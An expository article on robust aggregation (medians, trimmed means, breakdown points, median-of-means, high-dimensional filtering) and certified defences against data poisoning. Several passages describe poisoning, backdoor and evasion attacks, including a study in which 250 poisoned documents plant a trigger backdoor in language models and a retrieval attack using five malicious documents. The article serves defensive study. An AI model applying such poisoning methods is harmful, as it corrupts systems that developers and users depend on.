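# Robust aggregation and certified defences against data poisoning: from the median and trimmed mean to language model outputs

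## What does it mean to tolerate corrupted inputs?

Robust aggregation means combining many inputs into one result so that a limited number of bad inputs cannot do much harm. Statisticians have studied the problem since the 1960s, mostly for measurements that contain a few gross errors. Computer scientists have since extended this work to machine learning, where the inputs may be training examples, updates from computers that share the work of training, or the answers of several models. In this setting, someone may also supply bad inputs on purpose.

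Suppose eleven people guess the length of a wall in feet, and their guesses are the whole numbers from 15 to 25. The mean is 20, and so is the median, the sixth number in order of size. Now the person who guessed 25 writes down 2,225 instead. The mean jumps to 220. Kamath (2024) observes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that one changed data point can move a mean arbitrarily far from the truth, however many honest points surround it. The median is still 20. If the person who guessed 15 had written 2,225 instead, the median would have moved to 21.

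So the median tolerates a false entry and the mean does not. But "tolerates" can mean at least three different things here.

Tolerating corrupted inputs can mean that the estimate stays bounded. With five false entries out of eleven, the six honest ones keep the median between 15 and 25. Six false entries can move it to any value. Statisticians call the smallest share of corrupted entries that can make an estimate unbounded its breakdown point. Boundedness is a weak guarantee, because a bounded estimate can still be too inaccurate to use.

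Tolerating corrupted inputs can mean that the estimate stays close to the truth, which requires an assumption about where the honest numbers come from. In the standard case that Kamath describes, they are n draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, and an adversary then replaces a share η of them, with η below one third. With probability at least 95%, the median is within a constant multiple of 1/√n + η of the true mean. More data shrinks the first term, which is ordinary sampling error, but not the second.

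No estimator can eliminate the error caused by corrupted data, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. Take two normal distributions whose means differ by an amount proportional to the corrupted share. An adversary can mix suitable noise into each so that the two mixtures are identical. Even an infinite sample then cannot show which mean is correct. They also describe a distribution for which no estimator can be guaranteed to get close to the mean. In this distribution, the mean is the only value that ever repeats, so with honest data it can be identified as soon as a number appears twice. If the adversary's share is as large as the probability of that value, the adversary can delete every copy and remove the information needed to identify the mean.

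Tolerating corrupted inputs can also mean that the output does not change at all. Suppose the eleven guessers announce only their median rounded to the nearest ten, with halves rounded up. They announce 20, and this stays the same after anyone replaces any four of the guesses. Ten of the original guesses are 24 or less, so at least six of those survive, and the new median, which is the sixth-smallest number, is at most 24. The same count from the other end shows that it is at least 16, so it still rounds to 20. Five replacements can push the median to 25 and the announcement to 30. This argument does not depend on the wall's true length, so if the wall is 40 feet long, the announcement still withstands any four replacements but is wrong.

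### Ways of corrupting data

Peter Huber introduced the oldest formal model in 1964. Each data point comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a distribution Q of the adversary's choosing, so the sample comes from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) specifies that the adversary may know P and the estimation method, but does not see the sample and must draw the false points independently of one another. The number of false points is therefore random. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that only its average is fixed, with no cap. With eleven draws and an ε of 10%, about three samples in ten thousand will contain six or more false points, which is enough to move the median arbitrarily far.

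Much recent work assumes a stronger adversary. In what Diakonikolas and Kane call the strong contamination model, the adversary looks at all n honest points and replaces up to εn of them with any points it chooses. It can therefore target the points whose removal does the most damage.

Other models restrict the kind of change an adversary can make. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines one adversary who can only add points to an honest sample and another who can only blank points out, and notes that an adversary who can replace points can imitate both. Which adversary is realistic depends on the system. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) uses the add-only adversary because services constantly take in new reviews and feedback, whereas altering old records would require breaking in first. In supervised learning,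 where each example pairs an input with a label, another kind of adversary can change only the labels. This would fit a company that takes its own photographs and pays strangers to label them.

Seeing the data helps an adversary less than one might expect, according to Blanc and Valiant (2024) in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. They describe each adversary by assigning a weight to every possible change of one data point into another, and the average weight over the sample may not exceed 1. If every change has weight 1/η, the adversary can alter a share η of the points. If changing a label has weight 1/η and changing an input has infinite weight, the adversary can alter only labels. They prove that, for any such weights, a method that works against an adversary who chooses the corruptions without seeing the sample can be made to work against one who sees it,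 by collecting a larger sample and running the method on a random part of it.

The drawback is the larger sample, which in the general construction grows with the fourth power of the original size. Some growth is unavoidable. One example is estimating how many of m possible items are in use, when the adversary can delete data. Roughly √m samples are enough against an adversary who can't see the sample, but roughly m are needed against one who can. With few samples, the main evidence is how often an item appears twice, and an adversary who sees the repeats can delete them.

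Papers also differ in the unit they use for the attack budget. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned training sets, which is the number of examples that appear in only one of them. Adding or deleting an example counts as one, and replacing an example counts as two because it combines a deletion and an insertion. Flipping a label also counts as two, because a photograph labelled "cat" and the same photograph labelled "dog" are different examples. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) counts k deletions together with k insertions as k modifications, so an attack that only replaces examples or flips labels is half as large by its measure.

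The rounded median of the wall withstands four replacements, or nine insertions and deletions. Deleting the nine lowest guesses leaves a median of 24.5, and deleting the ten lowest leaves only the 25. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) finds the same ratio of about two for medians in general. A reader who compares two defences without checking whether each counts replacements or insertions and deletions can be off by about a factor of two.

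### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Data poisoning is the corruption of training examples to change what the trained model does. Attackers often don't need to break into anything. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who leave corrupted material on the web and wait for data-harvesting programs to collect it. In one of its examples, an attacker targets the spam filter SpamBayes by getting messages full of words from ordinary correspondence into the training set, labelled as spam. The trained filter then gives legitimate mail a higher spam score. This attack is untargeted because it makes the filter worse overall. A targeted attack aims at particular inputs, such as one speaker's pronunciation of one digit.

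A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in a picture. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it because the tests do not contain the trigger.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input at the time of use and leaves the training data alone, for example by putting black and white stickers on a road sign so that a vision system misreads it. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, poisoning happens at training time and evasion at deployment time, and backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control at both stages.

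Suppose someone proves that fifty poisoned examples cannot change how a model classifies a particular photograph of a stop sign. The proof covers only that photograph. The same sign with a yellow square on it is a different input and needs its own proof. Even that second proof would show only that the fifty examples do not change the answer. The answer could still be wrong, since a model trained on clean data might also misclassify the sign with the yellow square.

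### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a stated property of the output. Levine and Feizi give each test input a certificate that states a lower bound on the number of changes to the training set needed to alter its classification. The certified radius is the largest number of corrupted inputs for which the certificate holds. The rounded median of the wall has a certified radius of four replacements.

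Testing a defence against known attacks can only give an upper limit on how much poisoning it tolerates. If an attack with 300 poisoned examples succeeds, the defence tolerates fewer than 300. If the attack fails, a different one with the same number of examples may still succeed. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the space of possible poisoning attacks is nearly limitless, so withstanding known attacks doesn't rule out a new one that succeeds. NIST observes that researchers have repeatedly published defences against evasion that withstood weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones.

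Certificates err in the other direction, by underestimating robustness. An input with a certified radius of 3 might withstand 300 poisoned examples, even if nobody can prove it. The true radius lies between the largest certified radius and the size of the smallest known successful attack, and that gap can be wide.

A certificate computed from poisoned data can still be useful, because symmetric difference is the same in both directions. If the certificate holds for every training set within nine units of the one at hand, and the attacker made at most nine units of changes, then the clean set is covered and would have given the same answer. The defender cannot determine from the certificate whether the attacker stayed within nine units.

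### Shares and counts

Statistical guarantees usually limit the share of inputs that are corrupted, while the certificates above limit the number. For a data set of fixed size, either limit can be converted into the other. As the data set grows, a fixed share allows more corrupted inputs, while a fixed number does not.

A fixed number of false points affects the median less as honest points accumulate. Many people expected poisoned documents to lose influence in the same way as large language models train on more text, and earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data sets that grew in proportion to model size.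 They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 planted the backdoor at every model size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

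At the 0.1% that one earlier study assumed, an attacker would have needed around 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model. A guarantee against poisoning of 0.1% of the data is therefore very different from a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents, and which is stronger depends on the size of the corpus. The gibberish backdoor is simple, and it is not known whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for subtler behaviour or much larger models. In a smaller experiment with another backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

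A limit on the share of corrupted inputs must also specify which set of inputs the share is measured against. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports an attack on systems that look up documents before answering, in which five malicious documents per targeted question succeeded more than 90% of the time. Five documents are a negligible fraction of a large collection, but if the system passes only five to the model, they may be all the documents the model receives.

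### One prediction or the average

A pointwise guarantee covers the prediction on one particular input, while other guarantees cover the average over a distribution of inputs. For example, Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average loss on test data, assuming that the training data resembles the test data and that discarding outliers does little damage to the clean part. Such a bound can hold even when the attack succeeds, because a spam filter with a guaranteed accuracy of 99% may still block every message from one sender the attacker has chosen.

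Adding up pointwise certificates can understate the accuracy guaranteed across a whole test set. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, give an example with two test inputs, where the attacker can flip either prediction but not both. Neither prediction has a certificate, so the certified share is 0%, but one of the two will always be right, so accuracy cannot fall below 50%. They found a much smaller gap on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for one configuration and an attack of a single insertion or deletion. There, 67.85% of test images were correct and individually certified, while the guaranteed overall accuracy was 68.79%. They measured this only for the smallest possible attack because the overall figure takes a lot of computation.

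Papers define "certified accuracy" differently. Levine and Feizi follow the common usage, in which it means the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and individually certified. Wang and colleagues call that share the "certified fraction" and use "certified accuracy" for the guaranteed overall accuracy.

### What can be corrupted

The same questions about budget and promise arise for quite different kinds of input.

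| Corrupted input | Example | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | False readings in a list to be averaged | Share of the data points |
| Machines | Computers in distributed training that may send any message at all, known as Byzantine machines | Number or share of the machines |
| Training examples | Planted web pages, flipped labels | Insertions and deletions, or a share of the examples |
| Retrieved documents | Pages planted where a search step will hand them to a language model | Number among the documents retrieved |
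| Whole models | One compromised model among several whose answers a system combines | Number of models |

Which row applies depends partly on what the defender chooses to count as an input. If one supplier's model learned from ten thousand poisoned pages, defending against them page by page is hopeless, but someone who combines the answers of seven suppliers has to tolerate only one bad model out of seven.

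## Why do the median and the trimmed mean survive bad data?

The median and the trimmed mean survive bad data because they depend on an extreme value's rank, not its size. If someone in the wall example writes 2,225 feet, the median is the same as if they had written 26, because either number would be the largest on the list. A trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values before averaging, so it never uses the 2,225. The ordinary mean adds up every value, so a larger error shifts it more.

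### Where the idea came from

In 1960 the American statistician John Tukey examined normal samples that contain a few values from a wider distribution. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, recount his most surprising case, which compares two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean deviation (the average distance of the values from their centre). On exactly normal data the mean deviation has an efficiency of 88%, meaning that the standard deviation is as precise with 88% as much data. Tukey then drew a small share of the values from a normal distribution three times as wide, and the mean deviation became more precise than the standard deviation even when that share was below 1%.

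In *Robust Estimation* (1973), the statistician Frank Hampel gave the corresponding figures for estimates of the centre. When 10% of the values come from the wider distribution, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, roughly equal to the median's. A 6% trimmed mean stays above about 95% efficiency from clean data to 10% contamination.

Peter Huber worked on the problem at Berkeley in 1962–63, and Stigler (2010) calls his resulting 1964 article "astonishing and totally unexpected". Huber asked which estimator has the smallest variance in large samples if a known share of the data comes from the most damaging symmetric distribution. His answer lies between the mean and the median. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of the distances themselves. Huber's estimator squares the short distances and counts the long ones only in proportion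 to their length.

Hampel added the breakdown point in his doctoral thesis of 1968. He was using a straight line to approximate the effect of a small contamination, and he wanted some indication of how far he could trust the line. He recalls in his 2005 *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that the simplest one he could think of was the amount of contamination at which the estimate goes to infinity. The definition he published in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971) is asymptotic, meaning that it describes the limit as the sample size grows. In 1983, David Donoho and Huber gave a version for finite samples, which Davies and Gather restate in *Breakdown and Groups* (2005). This version counts how many of the n points in a sample are replaced, as in the wall example.

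Other sources define the breakdown point slightly differently. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) use the largest number of bad points that an estimator tolerates, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 0 instead of 1/n. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives the mean's breakdown point as 1/(N+1), the fraction of bad data after one bad point is added to N honest ones. These differences hardly matter in large samples.

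### How many bad points each estimator tolerates

One false number is enough to move the mean as far as the adversary likes, so its breakdown point is 1/n.

A trimmed mean discards the g smallest and the g largest of n numbers and averages the rest. If an adversary replaces g of the n numbers, any number above the largest honest value must be one of the replacements. There are at most g of these, so the trimming removes them all. It likewise removes any number below the smallest honest value, so the average lies between the smallest and the largest honest value. If the adversary instead makes g + 1 numbers enormous, the trimming misses one of them, which can move the average as far as the adversary wants. The breakdown point is therefore (g + 1)/n.

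The median is the trimmed mean that discards as many numbers as possible. When n is odd, it keeps only the middle number, and the adversary must replace (n + 1)/2 of the numbers. When n is even, it averages the two middle numbers, and replacing n/2 is enough because one of those two can then be false.

With the eleven guesses from 15 to 25, all three estimators fail at different points. The trimmed mean discards three guesses at each end. The adversary replaces the lowest guesses with 2,225, which does more damage than replacing the highest.

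| Guesses replaced | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 220.9 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 622.5 | 23 | 23 |
| 5 | 1,023.6 | 904.4 | 25 |
| 6 | 1,224.1 | 1,344.8 | 2,225 |

The trimmed mean fails at the fourth replacement, when it jumps to 463.8. The median doesn't fail until the sixth, but its error is then larger than that of the other two, because it equals the false number that most of the guesses now share.

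A more cautious adversary might write 26 five times instead of 2,225. The median would again be 25, while the trimmed mean would be 24.8 and the mean 24.1. The median has the largest error against this attack, even though it has the highest breakdown point of the three.

### Why half is the limit

The median has the highest possible breakdown point among estimators for which adding the same amount to every data point adds that amount to the estimate. The mean and the trimmed mean also have this property.

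Davies and Gather illustrate the limit with six measurements: 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and the same three numbers with a large λ added to each. The honest values may be near 1.5, with an adversary having moved three of them up, or near 1.5 + λ, with an adversary having moved three down. The sample is the same in both cases, so the estimator must give the same answer, which is far from the truth in at least one of them.

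The general proof is similar. Let T be an estimate that shifts with its data, so that adding a constant to every point adds the same constant to T. Take a sample x with an even number of honest points, and suppose that replacing half of them can never move T by more than some amount M. Add 3M to half of the points and call the result w. Since w differs from x in only half of its points, T(w) is within M of T(x). But w also differs in only half of its points from the sample in which every point has moved up by 3M. The estimate for that sample is T(x) + 3M, so T(w) must also be within M of T(x) + 3M. No number is within M of both, so no such M exists. With an odd number n of points, the same argument works for (n + 1)/2 replacements, which is exactly where the median breaks down.

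The proof fails for estimators that do not shift when the data shift. An estimator that always returns 20 feet never breaks down, and neither does one that computes the mean and then clips it to between 0 and 100 feet. Davies and Gather accept that such limits can be sensible when someone knows the range of possible values. But they object that without the shifting condition a breakdown point of 1 is usually easy to reach, so comparing breakdown points tells us very little.

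They also show that the limit depends on a fragile symmetry. If the fourth measurement is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the two halves are no longer exact copies, and one can construct an estimator that shifts with its data but does not break down on that sample. In reply, Hampel guessed that such an estimator would have a breakdown point of only 0.005 under his definition, which also counts small measurement errors as deviations.

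### Surviving is not the same as being accurate

Each replacement can move the median by at most one place in the ordering of the honest values, as the column of medians above shows. If an adversary replaces a share ε of a large sample, the median stays between the 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε quantiles of the honest values. For normal data with standard deviation σ, the median therefore moves by at most 0.025σ when 1% of the data is corrupted, 0.25σ at 10%, 0.67σ at 25% and 1.3σ at 40%. At 49% corruption, which is still below the median's breakdown point, it can move by 2.3σ.

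An adversary who adds false points at random, as in Huber's model, does less harm than one who can also choose which honest points disappear. If 10% of the points are false, the adversary in Huber's model can move the median of normally distributed data by about 0.14σ.

For small ε, the median's worst-case error grows almost linearly, at about 2.5εσ. Hampel's rule of thumb is that such linear approximations are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and remain usable somewhat beyond half of it. The median fits this rule well. At 12.5% corruption the approximation gives 0.31σ and the exact figure is 0.32σ, while at 40% the approximation gives 1.0σ and the exact figure is 1.3σ. The breakdown point is therefore useful even to someone who expects much less corruption, because it indicates how far the approximation can be trusted.

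These figures depend on honest values clustering around the middle. If half of the honest values are 0 and half are 100, replacing a very small share of them can move the median from one to the other.

Even without bad data, the median and the trimmed mean can differ from the mean when the distribution is lopsided. Waiting times, for example, often follow an exponential distribution, which has many short waits and a few long ones. If the mean wait is 1 hour, the median is 0.69 hours, and more data does not close the gap. A trimmed mean that discards 5% at each end converges to 0.89 hours, and one that discards 1% at each end converges to 0.96. Someone who wants the mean should therefore trim only as much as the expected corruption requires.

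Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, worked out how accurate a trimmed mean can be when the only assumption about the honest data is a finite variance. Their version has three steps:

1. Split the data into two halves of N points each.
2. Use the first half to find a low and a high cutoff. The share of points beyond each cutoff is 8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N, where δ is the failure probability that the statistician accepts.
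3. In the second half, move every value beyond a cutoff to that cutoff, and average the result.

Moving extreme values to the cutoff limits their influence in a similar way to discarding them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times σ(√ε + √(log(1/δ)/N)). As with the median, more data shrinks only the sampling error, the second term.

The √ε comes from the limit on how far an adversary can move the average. A false value cannot count for more than the cutoff, so the shift is at most roughly the corrupted share ε times the distance to the cutoff. Finite variance guarantees only that this distance is at most of order σ/√ε, which limits the shift to order σ√ε.

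No other estimator can improve on this rate. Lugosi and Mendelson consider a variable that takes the values σ/√ε and −σ/√ε with probability ε/2 each and is otherwise 0, so its true mean is 0. At ε = 1%, the nonzero values are 10σ and −10σ, each with probability 0.5%. An adversary who may alter 1% of the sample can change every 10σ to 0. The result looks just like an unaltered sample from a distribution whose mean is −0.05σ, and more data does not help tell the two apart, as with Diakonikolas and Kane's two normal distributions.

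The trimmed mean is more accurate when the data have lighter tails, because its cutoffs are closer to the centre. For distributions whose extremes are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, Lugosi and Mendelson improve the error bound from √ε to ε√log(1/ε), where ε is the fraction of corrupted data. Ignoring constants, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.02 when 1% of the data is corrupted, and from 0.01 to 0.0003 when 0.01% is corrupted. On exactly normal data, the median does slightly better, with an error proportional to ε.

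Trimming helps even when nobody has tampered with the data. Heavy-tailed distributions also produce extreme values, and a single one can ruin a mean as a false entry can. If we assume only finite variance, the mean's guaranteed error at failure probability δ is of order σ/√(δN), while the trimmed mean's is of order σ√(log(1/δ)/N). Ignoring constants, at a failure probability of one in a thousand these are about 32 times σ/√N for the mean and 2.6 times for the trimmed mean.

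The statistician has to choose ε in advance, but an upper limit on the corruption fraction is enough. The error bound then depends on that limit instead of the true fraction. The constants are a bigger practical problem. At 1% corruption, one of Lugosi and Mendelson's explicit bounds allows an error of 2.8σ however large the sample is, which is far more than their adversary is known to be able to cause. According to *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (2026), Oliveira and colleagues obtained sharp constants for the trimmed mean's sampling error under finite variance in 2025. They also showed that the trimmed mean achieves the best possible rate against adversarial contamination under assumptions weaker than finite variance.

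### What protection costs on clean data

The mean is the most precise of these estimators on clean normal data, so trimming loses some precision. Discarding 6% of the data at each end leaves an efficiency of about 97% relative to the mean, and discarding 25% leaves about 84%. The median's efficiency is about 64%, so the median of 100 measurements is about as precise as the mean of 64.

The more bad data a trimmed mean tolerates, the less efficient it is on normal data. Huber's estimator, a compromise between the mean and the median, largely avoids this trade-off. It can be tuned to keep about 95% efficiency on normal data, and *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) proved that estimators of this kind have a breakdown point of one half.

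Each data point can be thought of as pulling the estimate towards itself, and the estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls balance. The pull grows with distance without limit in a mean, but only up to a cap in Huber's estimator. If fewer than half of the points are false and they drag Huber's estimate far above all the honest ones, every honest point pulls it down with full force. The honest points outnumber the false ones, so the estimate cannot stay there.

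What counts as "far" depends on the spread of the data, so in practice one must also estimate that spread. The MIT notes use the median distance from the median and prove that the breakdown point stays the same. The standard deviation would be a poor choice, since one bad point can make it arbitrarily large.

### Median-of-means

Another way to combine the mean and the median is median-of-means, which splits the data into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. It equals the mean when there is only one group and the median when each data point is its own group.

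If we divide nine guesses into three groups without looking at their values, we might get (16, 20, 24), (17, 18, 22) and (19, 21, 23). The averages are 20, 19 and 21, and their median is 20. If someone changes the 24 to 2,224, the first average jumps to 753.3, but the median only moves to 21. More false numbers in the first group would still leave the median between 19 and 21. But if someone also changes the 22 in the second group to 2,224, two of the three averages are false and the median rises to 753.

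One bad point can spoil only one group. With k groups, fewer than k/2 bad points always leave a majority of the groups clean, so the median of the group averages stays within the range of the clean averages. An adversary who can choose which points to corrupt will put one in each of k/2 groups (rounded up if k is odd), and the method cannot tolerate that many in the worst case.

The number of bad points tolerated does not depend on the size of the data set. Twenty-one groups tolerate ten bad points whether the data set has 210 points or 2.1 million, so the tolerated share falls from almost 5% to about 0.0005%. The number of groups must grow with the data to tolerate a fixed fraction of bad points.

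Larger groups also help because averaging makes a lopsided distribution more symmetric, which brings the median of the averages closer to the mean. For waiting times with a mean of 1 hour, the median of single waits is 0.69 hours, but the median of averages of ten waits is about 0.97 hours.

*Uniform mean estimation via generic chaining* (2025) shows how to choose the number of groups. Assuming only finite variance, an average of B honest points falls within 4σ/√B of the true mean with probability at least 15/16. The median of the group averages can be further off than that only if about half of them are, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the number of groups grows. Without corruption, a number of groups proportional to log(1/δ) is enough to keep the failure probability below δ. If a fraction ε of the n points is corrupted, there should be at least 10εn groups, so that at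 least 90% of them are clean. At 1% corruption, that means groups of ten. The error is then of order σ√ε, which is the same rate as the trimmed mean and the best possible under finite variance.

This caution reduces accuracy when the data really are normal. With 1% corruption and groups of ten, an adversary can move the result by about 0.08σ, while the plain median would move by at most 0.025σ.

The same grouping works for estimates other than averages. *On deviation probabilities in non-parametric regression with heavy-tailed noise* (2023) fits a curve to each group and takes the median of the curves at each point. This again requires the number of outliers to be less than half the number of groups. Voting among classifiers trained on separate shards uses the same idea.

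When the number of bad points is unknown, the data can help choose k, the number of groups. *K-bMOM* (2020) describes a procedure that computes a confidence interval for each of many values of k. It then picks the smallest k for which that interval and the intervals for all larger values of k all have a value in common. The procedure has the breakdown point of the largest k tried, so including the plain median among the candidates raises it to about one half.

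## Why is a median of each coordinate not enough in many dimensions?

The estimators so far combine single numbers, but training examples and model updates are usually vectors, or lists of many numbers. The obvious way to extend the median to vectors is to take the median of each coordinate separately. This can keep each coordinate accurate by itself, but the whole vector can still be far from the true mean because small errors in thousands of coordinates add up.

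Suppose each honest vector has d = 10,000 independent coordinates, all normally distributed with standard deviation 1. An adversary adds false vectors until they make up 5% of a very large sample, placing each one standard deviation above the true mean in every coordinate. Half of all values in a coordinate lie below the median, and these all come from honest vectors. The median is therefore the 0.50/0.95 = 52.6% quantile of the honest values, which is 0.066 standard deviations above the true mean.

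An error of 0.066 in one coordinate hardly matters. But by Pythagoras' theorem, an error of e in each of d coordinates puts the estimate e√d from the truth, which is 6.6 when d = 10,000. A normal distribution centred on this estimate overlaps the true one by only about 0.1%. Sampling error also grows with the dimension, since the mean of n honest vectors is typically off by √(d/n), but it shrinks with more data, while the error of 6.6 does not.

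Each coordinate of a false vector looks ordinary, since about 16% of honest values are more than one standard deviation above the mean. The false vectors' distance from the mean is ordinary too. An honest vector's 10,000 squared deviations average about 1, so its distance is about √10,000 = 100, and each false vector's distance is exactly 100. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) mentions a simple strategy of discarding every vector longer than 2√d and averaging the rest. If the true mean is zero, the cutoff here is 2√10,000 = 200, so this strategy would keep every false vector and the average would be off by 5.

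That is still less than the error of the coordinate-wise median. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that false vectors at this distance do serious harm only when they err in roughly the same direction. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel. A defender can therefore look for a shared direction instead of judging each vector separately.

### The geometric median and the Tukey median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. Each vector pulls on it with the same force at any distance, so false vectors cannot move it arbitrarily far as long as most vectors are honest.

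The honest vectors hold the estimate in place only weakly, because they surround it at a distance of about 100 and their pulls nearly cancel. If the estimate moves a distance t towards the false vectors, each honest vector pulls it back with only about t/100 of its force, while each false vector pulls with its full force. These forces balance when 0.95 × t/100 is about 0.05, which gives t ≈ 5.3. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) prove in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* that an adversary can force an error of order ε√d in this estimate on normal data, where ε is the corrupted share.

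The Tukey median takes every direction into account. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any flat cut through the point leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the deepest point.

In the example, the direction that exposes the false vectors is the diagonal, along which all coordinates rise together. Along it, honest vectors have a standard deviation of 1 and false ones lie 100 above the true mean. The ordinary median of the measurements in this direction is off by only 0.066, compared with 6.6 for the coordinate-wise median, which never uses this direction. The Tukey median is off by at most 0.13 here, and for normal data its error is of order ε in any number of dimensions.

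However, it tolerates a smaller corrupted share. If the honest data are symmetric and the adversary only adds vectors, every cut through the true centre leaves about half of the honest vectors on each side, so the centre's depth is at least about (1 − ε)/2. A cut can separate a very distant point from all the honest data, so that point's depth is at most ε. When ε is below one third, ε is less than (1 − ε)/2, so the distant point cannot be the deepest.

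| Estimator | Error in the example | Worst-case error on normal data | Corrupted share that cannot move it arbitrarily far | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 6.6 | Order ε√d | Below one half | Fast |
| Geometric median | 5.3 | At least order ε√d | Below one half | Fast |
| Tukey median | At most 0.13 | Order ε | Below one third, for symmetric data with added vectors | NP-hard |

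No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Diakonikolas and Kane describe another method with an error of order ε. It combines ordinary medians along a set of directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. For d = 10,000, even 2^d has 3,011 digits.

### Why a shifted mean leaves a trace in the variance

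In 2016 Lai and colleagues found a method that is both fast and nearly as accurate as the Tukey median. The same year, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues independently presented another in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. Both methods use the fact that false vectors cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance.

Suppose a share ε of the vectors is corrupted and moves the mean by δ in some direction. These vectors must lie δ/ε from the true mean on average in that direction. Their average squared distance is then at least (δ/ε)², which adds at least ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the average over all vectors. If 5% of the vectors are corrupted and the honest variance in that direction is 1, moving the mean by 1 adds at least 20, while moving it by 0.1 can add as little as 0.2. In the example, the variance along the diagonal is about 476.

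An adversary can hide a small shift by deleting honest vectors as well as adding false ones. The most extreme honest vectors contribute part of the variance. If the adversary replaces them with false vectors at similar distances on one side, the mean moves but the variance stays about the same. For normal data, the most extreme fraction ε of the vectors contributes variance of order ε log(1/ε). Setting δ²/ε equal to this gives a hidden shift δ of order ε√log(1/ε), which is about 0.09 at 5% corruption if we ignore constants.

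### The filter

The basic filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues assumes that honest data are normal with variance 1 in every direction. It works as follows:

1. Discard any vectors that are obviously too far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining vectors and their covariance matrix, which determines the variance in every direction.
3. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
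4. If the difference is at most of order ε log(1/ε), return the mean.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each vector lies from the mean in that direction. Find a cutoff with at least four times as many vectors beyond it as honest data would put there, remove those vectors, and return to step 2.

The filter may remove some honest vectors, but it removes more false ones, so each round leaves a cleaner sample. In the example, step 3 finds the diagonal. Along it, the honest vectors lie about 5 below the sample mean and the false ones 95 above it, so one cutoff removes all the false vectors. A subtler attack may take more rounds to filter, and some false vectors may remain, but they cannot move the mean much.

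When honest data have heavier tails, there may be no such cutoff. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a randomised filter for this case. It gives each of the most extreme vectors a score equal to its squared distance from the mean in the suspicious direction, draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score, and removes the vectors that score above it. Another version reduces each vector's weight in proportion to its score. They report that the randomised version usually needs a few rounds on real data, whereas reweighting may need as many rounds as there are false vectors.

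Lai and colleagues use the variance differently, because the mean may not have moved in the direction with the most variance. An adversary can place a tenth of the false vectors along one line, far out on both sides of the mean, which raises the variance along that line without moving the mean. The adversary can then use the rest to shift the mean at right angles to the line.

One method first discards distant vectors, which limits the total variance the false ones can add. The remaining false vectors can still add a lot of variance in some directions but not in most, so the sample mean is accurate enough to keep in the half of the directions with the least variance. The method repeats the procedure in the other half until one dimension remains, where it takes the median. With 10,000 dimensions, this takes about 14 halvings. The error grows with √log d, where d is the number of dimensions,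 instead of √d. Here √log d is about 3 and √d is 100. In a reported test, a problem with 500 dimensions and 5,000 samples took a couple of seconds on a laptop.

### How accurate can an estimate be?

The best possible error depends on what the defender can assume about the honest data. The table gives the error due to corruption when the sample is large. The sizes are for 5% corruption and ignore constants. The variance is 1 in each direction in the first three rows and at most 1 in the last.

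| Honest data | Error of fast algorithms | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | ε√log(1/ε), or 0.09 | ε, or 0.05 |
| Tails no heavier than normal | ε√log(1/ε), or 0.09 | ε√log(1/ε), or 0.09 |
| Bounded fourth moments, which limit extreme values less strictly | ε^(3/4), or 0.11 | ε^(3/4), or 0.11 |
| Bounded variance only | √ε, or 0.22 | √ε, or 0.22 |

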